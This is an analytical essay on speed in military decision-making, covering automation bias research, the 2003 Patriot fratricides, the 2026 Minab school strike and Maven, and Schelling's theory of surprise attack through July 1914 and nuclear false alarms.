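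Virilio then argues that speed also takes power away from rulers. As weapons get faster, fewer people can take part in deciding how to respond, until only a head of state has time to decide, and finally only a machine. He therefore read the 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union more as an attempt to keep political decisions in human hands than as a limit on the number of missiles.

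In *Virilio's Parting Song*, Karatzogianni and Robinson trace the same theme in Virilio's late book *The Administration of Fear*. Virilio says there that the need to be faster than the adversary benefits whoever is fastest but does terrible damage overall. He also says that emergencies leave no time for reflection and replace law with a kind of lawless power. Karatzogianni and Robinson apply this to France after the terrorist attacks of November 2015. When the president asked for emergency powers, legislators felt they had no time to argue in the first week, and hardly any dared to oppose him. The government kept renewing the powers until 2017, when it wrote many of them into permanent law.

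In 1997 the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont accused Virilio of misusing scientific terms, for example by confusing velocity with acceleration. The criticism makes his writing look less rigorous than he presents it, but it doesn't refute his claim about who gets to decide. A more serious objection is that he treats acceleration as a force that drives politics by itself. If he is right about the 1972 agreement, two governments noticed that they were losing time to make decisions and acted on it, which suggests that they had a choice. He also uses "speed" for missiles, transport and television, although a government might want to slow one and not the others.

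Finally, slow actors often have power too. North Vietnam defeated the United States largely by outlasting it, and sanctions or a siege can work because whoever imposes them is willing to wait. Virilio's general theory does not easily explain these cases. They are compatible with the narrower claim that a short deadline shifts power towards whoever sets it, and that claim fits the events in London in 2013 and 2018 well.

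### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) question whether AI will make wars faster. They separate *prediction*, which means filling in missing information, from *judgement*, which means deciding what outcomes are worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and they expect this to make judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter. Someone has to decide what to do about each additional prediction.

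Imagine software that estimates a probability $p$ that a lorry is carrying missiles. Let $B$ be the benefit of destroying a real missile carrier and $C$ the harm of hitting a civilian lorry by mistake. Ignoring the separate limits set by the law of war, a strike is worthwhile only if $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

On an empty road, where $C$ might equal $B$, the threshold is 50 percent. Next to a school, $C$ might be nine times as large as $B$, and the threshold rises to 90 percent. A lorry with $p = 0.8$ would be above the first threshold but below the second. The software supplies $p$, but a person has to supply $B$ and $C$.

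If someone can fix $B$ and $C$ in advance for every lorry, a machine can apply the rule each time, and authority moves to the top of the organisation. But junior officers have to judge each lorry separately if $B$ and $C$ depend on the street, the hour and the state of the peace talks. Goldfarb and Lindsay think war usually resembles the second case. They sort military tasks as follows.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
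|---|---|---|
| **Goals easy to define** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Goals hard to define** | People work with machines: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

In *Prediction and Judgment* (International Security, 2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect the enemy to adapt. An army facing good target-recognition software will try to change the problem by hiding, poisoning the data, spreading disinformation or presenting targets that are morally harder to attack. It may also leave its opponent's army alone and try to divide its opponent's alliance. For these reasons, they think AI could make wars "more protracted and less decisive", though they accept that faster and more volatile wars are possible.

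Lindsay went further on his own in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, where he jokes that war at machine speed will always be ten years away. He argues that commercial AI works well because businesses operate among stable institutions, with shared standards and many similar cases to learn from, and that war destroys those conditions. One of the eight conditions he lists as favouring machine learning is that the thing being learned must not change quickly, which is a problem for anyone who expects AI to speed up war. If AI makes the enemy change tactics every week instead of every year, last month's training data becomes less useful.

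He also recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who left an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, which nobody could do in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

Some of this has dated. Maven's software now covers far more of the targeting process than a sceptic would have expected in 2020, and a language model that ranks targets by strategic importance does part of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement. They could reply that a person still has to say what makes a target important. But a tired officer may simply accept the model's ranking, in which case nobody exercises the judgement they expected to become more valuable. Lindsay's argument has held up better, partly because he named intelligence analysis and administration as promising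 areas for AI, and these make up much of Maven's work. His point about changing tactics is a matter of degree, since an army that can update its software every week could keep up with an enemy that changes tactics every month.

### Where being faster pays

Air defence is the clearest case against the sceptics. White notes that the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome predict where an incoming weapon will be and can fire at it automatically. The data are good, the goal is easy to define and the defender has only seconds to act. Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory can accommodate this example, because good data and a clear goal put air defence in the top left corner of their table. But the example shows that some combat tasks belong in that corner along with logistics.

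Counter-battery fire, which means shelling the enemy's artillery after it has fired, works in a similar way. Radar tracks the incoming shells and calculates where they came from. The enemy crew knows this and drives off as soon as it can. Return fire can catch the gun only if

$$t_{\text{locate}} + t_{\text{order}} + t_{\text{flight}} < t_{\text{stay}}$$

where $t_{\text{stay}}$ is how long the gun remains in place after its first shot. Suppose the crew stays for 180 seconds, the radar needs 20 and the return shells fly for 40. That leaves 120 seconds to give the order and aim. If this takes five minutes, the shells land in an empty field. Cutting it to 90 seconds gives a good chance of a hit. Cutting it further to 9 seconds adds little against this crew, although it would allow a hit on a better one that leaves after 75 seconds. Extra speed is worth a great deal near the threshold and not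 much elsewhere.

Ukraine's artillery uses software called GIS Arta to pass targets to guns within range, which shortens this interval. Drones have shortened it too, because the operator who finds a vehicle can often attack it immediately. White also points to Ukrainian drones that guide themselves over the last stretch of an attack. Their advantage seems to come mainly from autonomy rather than tempo, since they can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, which is useful even if they fly no faster.

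### From battles to wars

It is much harder to show that tempo wins wars. Boyd's own slides contain a good counterexample. In 1918 small groups of German assault troops slipped through gaps in the Allied lines without waiting for their neighbours. Boyd records that this succeeded immediately for platoons, companies and battalions but ultimately failed for corps and armies. The leading troops became exhausted and outran their supplies, commanders learned too slowly where the advance was working, and General Ludendorff sent reserves against the strongest resistance.

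Germany's later campaigns suggest that speed works best against an opponent that has no time to recover. In 1940 the German army defeated France in six weeks. In 1941 it used similar methods against the Soviet Union, advanced much farther and captured whole armies, but the Soviet government had room to retreat and millions of men to call up.

Even a complete military victory may not bring the political result it was meant to achieve. In 2003 US forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then fought an insurgency and stayed until 2011. *The Weakness of OODA* (From the Green Notebook, 2021) argues that many forces win the fighting but lose the war because tactics don't simply scale up to strategy. In Ukraine, where both sides have shortened their kill chains, Russian forces took less than 1 percent of the country in 2024. The Lowy Institute article describes both armies still rapidly deploying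 AI-enabled drones in September 2026, more than four years after the invasion. The war in Ukraine shows that targeting can be fast while the war stays slow, but it doesn't show what would happen if only one side got faster.

Governments have reasons to overlook this. Freedman (2025) writes that the advantages of a short war are so obvious that nobody can make a case for knowingly starting a long one. Admitting that a war might drag on can also look like doubt about one's own army. A plan that promises speed is therefore easier to approve, even if the enemy is unlikely to cooperate.

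### What speed could have achieved in Iran

CENTCOM's totals for the 2026 campaign count targets struck, so they can't show whether the United States got what it wanted from the war. If the aim is to destroy missile launchers, each launcher hit is progress, provided someone also knows how many are left. But if the aim is to stop Iran from ever building a nuclear weapon, success depends on what survived underground and on what the country's leaders choose to do over the following years.

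Targeting speed is a weak explanation for the political result, whatever that turns out to be, because the speed of analysis doesn't seem to have limited the campaign. Faster analysis would have mattered most against mobile launchers, which can drive away before an aircraft arrives, as an enemy gun can before counter-battery fire lands. CENTCOM's totals don't show how many of the 13,000 targets were mobile or how many other mobile targets escaped, so they can't be used to measure that benefit. Faster analysis could have helped destroy more launchers without bringing Iran's leaders any closer to accepting American terms.

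### When speed gives an advantage

Speed is likely to help when:

- The target or threat will be gone by a certain time, and the force would otherwise miss that deadline.
- The step that gets faster is the one holding up the rest.
- The information is already good enough that a few more minutes of checking would change very little.
- The opponent can't recover between blows, as France couldn't in 1940.
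- Supplies and communications can keep up with the leading units.

It is likely to help little, or do harm, when:

- The target is a building that will still be there next week.
- The error is in the data or in the commander's idea of what the enemy wants, so that a faster force makes the same mistake sooner.
- The enemy can respond by hiding, setting traps for the software, moving the fight elsewhere or waiting.
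- The people a short deadline shuts out know something that the commander doesn't.
- Success depends on the other side agreeing to something after the shooting stops.

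## Human judgment when time is short

People usually make more mistakes when they have to decide faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. An officer who glances at a satellite picture for two seconds sees a roof. In a minute she may notice the football pitch beside it, and in ten minutes she can compare the picture with an older one. After an hour she has probably seen all she can in it, so a second hour adds very little.

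A simple curve describes this. Suppose a reviewer spends $t$ minutes on each target, and let $c$ be the fraction of wrong targets that she catches:

$$c = c_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}\right) \quad \text{for } t > t_0$$

She needs $t_0$ minutes to open and read the file, and she catches nothing before then. A small $\tau$ means she finds mistakes quickly once she starts looking. The ceiling $c_{\max}$ is the most she could catch with the information she has. More time brings her closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise it, so another week with the same databases wouldn't have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

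A reviewer who sees a confident recommendation from a machine may also stop checking early, even with plenty of time left. Because of this automation bias, a long review period is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

### Measuring automation bias

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice from a machine, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who approves a building as a target because the software ranked it highly may be making an error of commission. If she doesn't check the date of a photograph because the software hasn't flagged it, she may be making an error of omission.

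To measure errors of commission, researchers use cases with known answers and have the machine give wrong advice on some of them. It isn't enough to count how often people agree with the wrong advice, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. A better design records each person's own answer, then shows the advice and lets the person change the answer. The rate of automation bias is then

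$$\frac{\text{people who switch from a right answer to the machine's wrong one}}{\text{people who start with a right answer and get wrong advice}}$$

Better software can raise this error rate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Accurate software can still be the safer choice. If a system is wrong about 10 targets in 100 and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, 5 wrong targets get through. If a better system is wrong about 2 in 100, but reviewers trust it more and catch only a tenth of the mistakes, 1.8 get through. A commander who assumed that reviewers still caught half would expect only 1 wrong target to get through.

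### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran their own experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in a 2022 survey. To match the cadets, they chose only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell by the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds, and the last five were harder because the pictures hid more of the aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the recommendation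 was right or wrong at random.

The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and the mistake was impossible. In a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3) don't overlap.

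Cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the source. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it was well tested as when told it was still in testing, while this made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

The public may not have learned the task. They got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 percent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove West Point's training made the difference. The cadets volunteered in return for a few bonus points, and they took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots were far more familiar.

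The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds, but this is doubtful evidence that distrust of machines is a much bigger problem than trust. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to refuse roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

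The experiment provides less evidence about haste, because every participant was in a hurry and Kahn and colleagues don't compare the 7-second rounds with the 10-second ones. Participants also all answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it.

### Changing the clock

Other researchers have varied the time or the order of the steps, but with civilians doing civilian tasks. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave online workers an AI prediction and different amounts of time to make their own. More time made the workers less likely to stick with a wrong AI prediction. In a second experiment, the researchers gave workers more time and an explanation on the cases where the AI's confidence was lowest. This improved results on the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong. A headquarters could also spend more of its review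 time on low-confidence predictions, but this would help only if the software's confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong.

Time pressure doesn't affect everyone in the same way. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from the rest. Haste can also lead people to reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

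Making people wait for an AI's advice or decide for themselves first seems to reduce their reliance on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to wait for the suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI showed its advice with an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a busy staff might well switch them off.

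Relying less on AI isn't always an improvement, though. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on the kind of work they normally do. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step didn't make them slower.

If that held for targeting, requiring officers to make their own judgment first would add little time, but it would be hard to arrange. A radiologist can look at the X-ray before seeing the AI's assessment, whereas a targeting officer often sees a site only because the software has put it on her list. These participants also weren't under pressure from a commander waiting for the answer.

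### Minutes per target

A day has 1,440 minutes, so the average time available for each target is

$$\text{minutes per target} = \frac{1{,}440 \times \text{reviewers on duty}}{\text{targets per day}}$$

If 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock, as in the earlier example of 20 teams, one reviewer can spend 28.8 minutes on each target when there are 1,000 a day, and just under 6 minutes when there are 5,000. The figure of 20 is invented. Keeping that many people on duty all day takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

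The speed–accuracy curve shows how many more mistakes reviewers could miss when they lose those minutes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the proposed targets are wrong, reviewers need 2 minutes to read a file ($t_0 = 2$), $\tau$ is 5 minutes, and reviewers catch at most 80 percent of the mistakes, however long they take.

| Reviewers | Targets per day | Minutes each | Mistakes caught | Wrong targets approved |
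|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 28.8 | 80% | 10 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 5.8 | 42% | 144 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 28.8 | 80% | 51 |

With the same 20 reviewers, five times as many targets produce 14 times as many wrong approvals. If the headquarters also hires five times as many reviewers, each target gets as much scrutiny as before, and wrong approvals rise fivefold, in proportion to the number of targets. If these reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each target, as reported from Gaza, they would catch no wrong targets because they wouldn't have finished reading the file. Kahn and colleagues think the 20-second figure was probably wrong.

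Some targets need less review time than the average. If staff have already checked 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets before the war starts, 20 reviewers have 144 minutes for each of the remaining 200, provided the early checks are still valid on the day of the strike. Alternatively, the reviewers can spend 5 minutes on each of 900 isolated radar sites and missile batteries and about four hours on each of the 100 targets near homes or schools, but only if the file shows which targets those are.

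### One minute at a Patriot battery

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot air defence battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A press account in the AI Incident Database also gives a figure of one minute, but for the Tornado's flying time from 16 miles away. The jet would have to fly at 960 miles an hour to cover that distance in a minute, which is too fast for a jet coming in to land, so the board's figure is better.

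Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The board thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the crew only needed to hold fire a little longer. But they believed a missile was coming, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

Several earlier failures had made that minute dangerous. The Tornado's identification transponder wasn't answering, most likely because its power supply had failed without warning in the cockpit. A working transponder alone would have prevented the shot. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world,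 which made them much too broad for Iraq.

The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Patriot to show how an organisation can build automation bias into its routines. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgment. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. This is consistent with the findings of the British board, whose criticisms included those procedures.

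John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned about this kind of accident in a 1992 paper. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls an Army general describing the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone who has watched an empty screen all day can reliably overrule a computer in that last minute. He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

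After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a delay by keeping the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before a missile was fired. On 2 April the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The delay failed because the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the launchers would fire without another order once they left standby.

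The Air Force then allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq had no ballistic missiles left to fire, so the restriction harmed no one. The Army later made less drastic changes, adding oversight of decisions to fire and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley thought they still had too little training.

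### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. At least 123 children died, and counts of the total dead range from more than 150 to more than 170. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that it was walled off from the base by 2017 and had painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018.

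Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission concluded that US forces hadn't done everything feasible to verify the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and by late September the Pentagon had not released its own investigation.

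Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials involved in that investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. According to their account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the main intelligence database still listed the site as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike then shortened the time for finalising targets. With Maven, staff did much of the work on target lists in several minutes instead of hours.

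According to the same officials, some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission, a kind of error the West Point experiment didn't measure. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

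The officials also said nobody from the civilian-harm team had reviewed the site. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve it.

It isn't known whether AI helped move the school up the list. The Los Angeles Times says the site went into Maven with its wrong label, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The software may have ranked it highly, or people may have chosen it and used Maven to assemble the plan. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. No one has published how long the final reviewers spent on the site or exactly what they saw. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was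 Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that they used seven-year-old images that didn't show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures from 2017 and 2018, unless the military's images were less clear or nobody looked closely.

Haste is only part of the explanation. The military had about seven years to connect the analyst's remarks to the database, and a reviewer who saw only the database could have studied it for a day without learning about the school. But looking at a recent picture would have taken only a few minutes. The building wasn't going to move, so the deadline came from the plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Patriot crew, by contrast, couldn't have postponed the missile they thought was coming.

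### Where the saved time goes

The best argument for faster software is that it gives people more time to think. Copying coordinates from one screen to another takes little judgment, and if software does it, an officer can use those minutes to check whether the file identifies the target correctly. The argument also applies to Minab. If Washington was going to demand 1,000 targets in a day anyway, staff without Maven would have had even less time to check them.

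Suppose an officer works 600 minutes a day on $n$ cases and needs $g$ minutes to gather the information for each. The time left for judging each case is

$$j = \frac{600}{n} - g$$

With 10 cases and 50 minutes of gathering, she has 10 minutes to judge each one. Software then cuts the gathering to 5 minutes.

| | Cases per day | Gathering | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 50 min | 10 min |
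| Same workload | 10 | 5 min | 55 min |
| Four times as many cases | 40 | 5 min | 10 min |
| Eight times as many cases | 80 | 5 min | 2.5 min |

The software gives her more time to judge each decision as long as her workload less than quadruples. If her workload exactly quadruples, the organisation benefits from 30 more decisions a day with no loss of scrutiny. If it grows further, the process is still faster, but her judgment gets worse because she has less time for each decision than she had before the software.

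The saved time is more likely to be used for judgment when something other than analysis limits the number of strikes. In the last nine days of the Iran campaign, US forces struck about 220 targets a day. Twenty reviewers would have had more than two hours for each target, so there was little reason to hurry them, although no public record shows how long they took. In air defence, if better sensors identify an aircraft earlier, the crew can wait longer before it has to fire, as was needed in the Tornado case.

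Saved time will probably go into more strikes when analysis is the bottleneck and leaders want as many targets as possible. It can also let fewer people do the work, as in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, and then each person may have no more time than before. The reported preparations for Minab suggest that saved time does not turn into care by itself. Maven cut hours from preparing the target lists, but the Pentagon had dismissed most of the people who could have used those hours to look for civilians.

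Software can also do some of the checking. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that since the strike Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some anomalies. This could help a reviewer catch more errors if it finds evidence she would never have seen. But even before Maven had this feature, staff reportedly expected it to catch outdated intelligence, and now they have a better reason to stop checking for themselves.

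## Haste in a crisis between armed states

A headquarters that postpones a strike on a building usually loses little, because the building will still be there tomorrow. But a government that expects an attack may think it is too dangerous to wait. If it stops to check whether the threat is real, its enemy may strike first and destroy the forces it needs to fight back. It may therefore attack even though it would have preferred peace, and its enemy may attack for the same reason.

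### How fear of an attack can cause one

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s, gave the best-known account of this problem. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But each may shoot because he fears the other will, or because he thinks the other is frightened enough to shoot.

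An earlier paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asked whether two people who reason correctly could still fall into this trap. An invented example shows how they could. Suppose two governments would each suffer these losses in a crisis:

| | Enemy waits | Enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **We wait** | 0 | 100 |
| **We strike** | 20 | 60 |

Peace is the best result for both. But if the enemy is going to strike anyway, it is better to strike too. Let $p$ be the probability that the enemy strikes. Waiting costs $100p$ on average, and striking costs $20(1-p) + 60p$. Striking is therefore the smaller loss when

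$$p > \frac{1}{3}$$

A government that puts the danger at 10 percent will wait. Now suppose that neither government knows exactly what the other is like. Each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is aggressive and will attack whatever happens. There is a 30 percent chance that the other is nervous: it wants peace, but its bombers are so exposed that it will attack once it puts the danger above 5 percent. Otherwise the other government is calm and has the limit of one third. Both governments know all this, and reason as follows:

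1. An aggressive government will attack, so the danger is at least 10 percent.
2. That is above a nervous government's limit, so a nervous government will attack too. The danger is now 40 percent.
3. That is above a calm government's limit, so a calm government will also attack.

Two calm governments can therefore go to war because each sees a 10 percent chance that the other is aggressive. If the chance that the other was nervous had been 20 percent instead of 30, the danger would have stopped at 30 percent and both would have waited.

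In a crisis, a government that decides to strike must do so quickly, because there is an advantage in striking first or responding fastest. Schelling called this advantage a *premium on haste*. A summary of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* on the website Athenarium quotes his warning about technology that "puts a premium on haste in a crisis". He thought such technology made war more likely. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints a passage that describes the worst confrontation as one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and to lose if it is slow.

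Schelling held that the size of this premium depends on how governments build and base their forces. Suppose both sides in the example put their weapons where a surprise attack can't destroy them. Striking first then brings a loss of 95, because the enemy will retaliate, and being struck brings a loss of 100 whether or not one strikes too. Striking is the smaller expected loss only if $100p > 95 + 5p$, which would require a probability above 1. Neither government gains anything by hurrying, even if they distrust each other as much as before.

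*The Strategy of Conflict* points out that, contrary to the usual advice on limiting missile numbers, larger arsenals can be safer when the worry is surprise attack. Suppose each side has the same number of missiles and each attacking missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 100, about 20 of the attacked side's missiles survive. If both have 500, about 100 survive. When 50 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, the larger arsenals are more stable. But if every missile then carries three warheads, the attacker can aim three at each target, and only about 4 of the 500 survive ($500 \times 0.2^3$).

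Enemies therefore share an interest in protecting each other's ability to retaliate. Schelling argued for cooperating with an enemy to prevent surprise attack in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay that the journal Daedalus reprinted in 2005.

### July 1914

Schelling's main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. In the extract on Isegoria, he describes railways and army reserves as two pieces of machinery that together made mobilisation hard to stop and dangerous to interrupt. Each army had to call up reservists and take them to the frontier by train, on a timetable that officers had spent years preparing. A country preparing to defend itself took the same steps as one preparing to attack.

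Germany had the most reason to hurry. Its generals expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could assemble its army. Every day that Russia mobilised ahead of Germany left less time to do this. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, so mobilisation would lead almost immediately to the invasion of a neutral country.

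Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. The next day the Russian tsar ordered a general mobilisation, then cut it back to a partial one after a telegram from the German emperor. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one later, and on 30 July he ordered general mobilisation again. Germany demanded on 31 July that Russia stop mobilising within 12 hours, and declared war on Russia on 1 August.

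The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the railway plans drove the statesmen into war. The exchange that best supports his case took place in Berlin on 1 August 1914. The emperor briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that he couldn't improvise the movement of a million men. But Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* recounts that the head of the army's railway division later published a book to prove that he could have sent four of the seven armies east within two weeks. The general staff had also kept a separate plan for an eastern campaign up to date until 1913.

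In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, the American historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects the idea that the statesmen lost control, arguing that they understood general mobilisation would probably mean war. The German chancellor held back his own generals so that Russia would mobilise first and take the blame, which suggests he did not think every hour was decisive. The German historian Fritz Fischer went further and argued that Germany's leaders had wanted a war to expand their power. Moltke also wanted to fight before Russia became too strong, but he expected that to take a few years, so his fear did not require a decision within hours.

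The political scientist Stephen Van Evera attributes the timetables to a belief among generals across Europe that the attacker had a large advantage, which led them to write plans that depended on moving first. Machine guns and trenches soon turned out to favour the defender. Governments could also choose to give up some speed. On 30 July France kept its troops about ten kilometres back from the German border, partly to show Britain that it wasn't the aggressor.

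The timetables probably sped up the last two days of the crisis, because Germany's plan left almost no time to negotiate after Russia mobilised. But they explain less about why war broke out. Officers had designed them for a particular strategy, and governments had allowed that strategy to become the only one available. Schelling's mechanism can work even if moving first wasn't decisive, as long as the leaders thought it was.

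### Minutes to decide

Nuclear missiles made the deadlines much shorter. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. One launched from a submarine close to the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Each side knows where the other's missile silos are, so a government may fear losing its missiles unless it fires them before the attack lands. *Launch on warning* means firing them as soon as sensors indicate an incoming attack.

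The time left for the decision is roughly

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{flight}} - t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{check}} - t_{\text{launch}}$$

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that sensors need 2 minutes to detect the attack, officers need 8 to check the warning and reach the president, and crews need 10 to receive the order and launch. If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 10 minutes to decide. If they take 15, the other steps alone take 5 minutes too long, so he would have to give the order before officers had finished checking the warning, let someone else decide, or retaliate with whatever survived.

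Experience can't prepare anyone very well for the haste of a crisis between armed states. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* describes people who have never been through such a crisis having to manage one "on an extraordinarily demanding time schedule" (quoted in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic*, 2026).

Several false alarms have tested the people who had to check the warnings:

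- On 9 November 1979, screens at US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data for an exercise into the live warning system. Officers called the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.
- On 3 June 1980, the screens showed missiles again, but the number kept jumping up and down. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors. A cheap computer chip had failed, and it caused a second false alarm three days later.
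- On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He didn't trust the new system, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

In the American cases, a few minutes were enough because officers could compare the warning with information from other sensors. More time looking at the same faulty screen would not have helped much. Petrov had less evidence, because ground radar could not yet have detected a missile so far away. He relied mostly on his idea of what a real attack would look like. Nobody knows how close any of these alarms came to causing a launch. Petrov had no authority to order one, so his superiors might have prevented one even if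 he had believed the satellites.

AI could give the president more time to decide. If software cut the time needed to check a warning from 8 minutes to 1, a president facing a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive would have 17 minutes instead of 10. But software that learned from past data might handle an unfamiliar false alarm badly, since governments have very few real attacks or near-misses to train it on.

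### How governments bought time

A government can wait much longer to respond to a warning if it doesn't need to launch its silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. A submarine hidden at sea can still retaliate weeks after a surprise attack, so a president who doubts the warning can wait to see whether any warheads land. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wanted strategic forces that wouldn't go off at the first alarm. Submarines come closest to meeting that aim, although the United States and Russia have also kept their land-based missiles on high alert.

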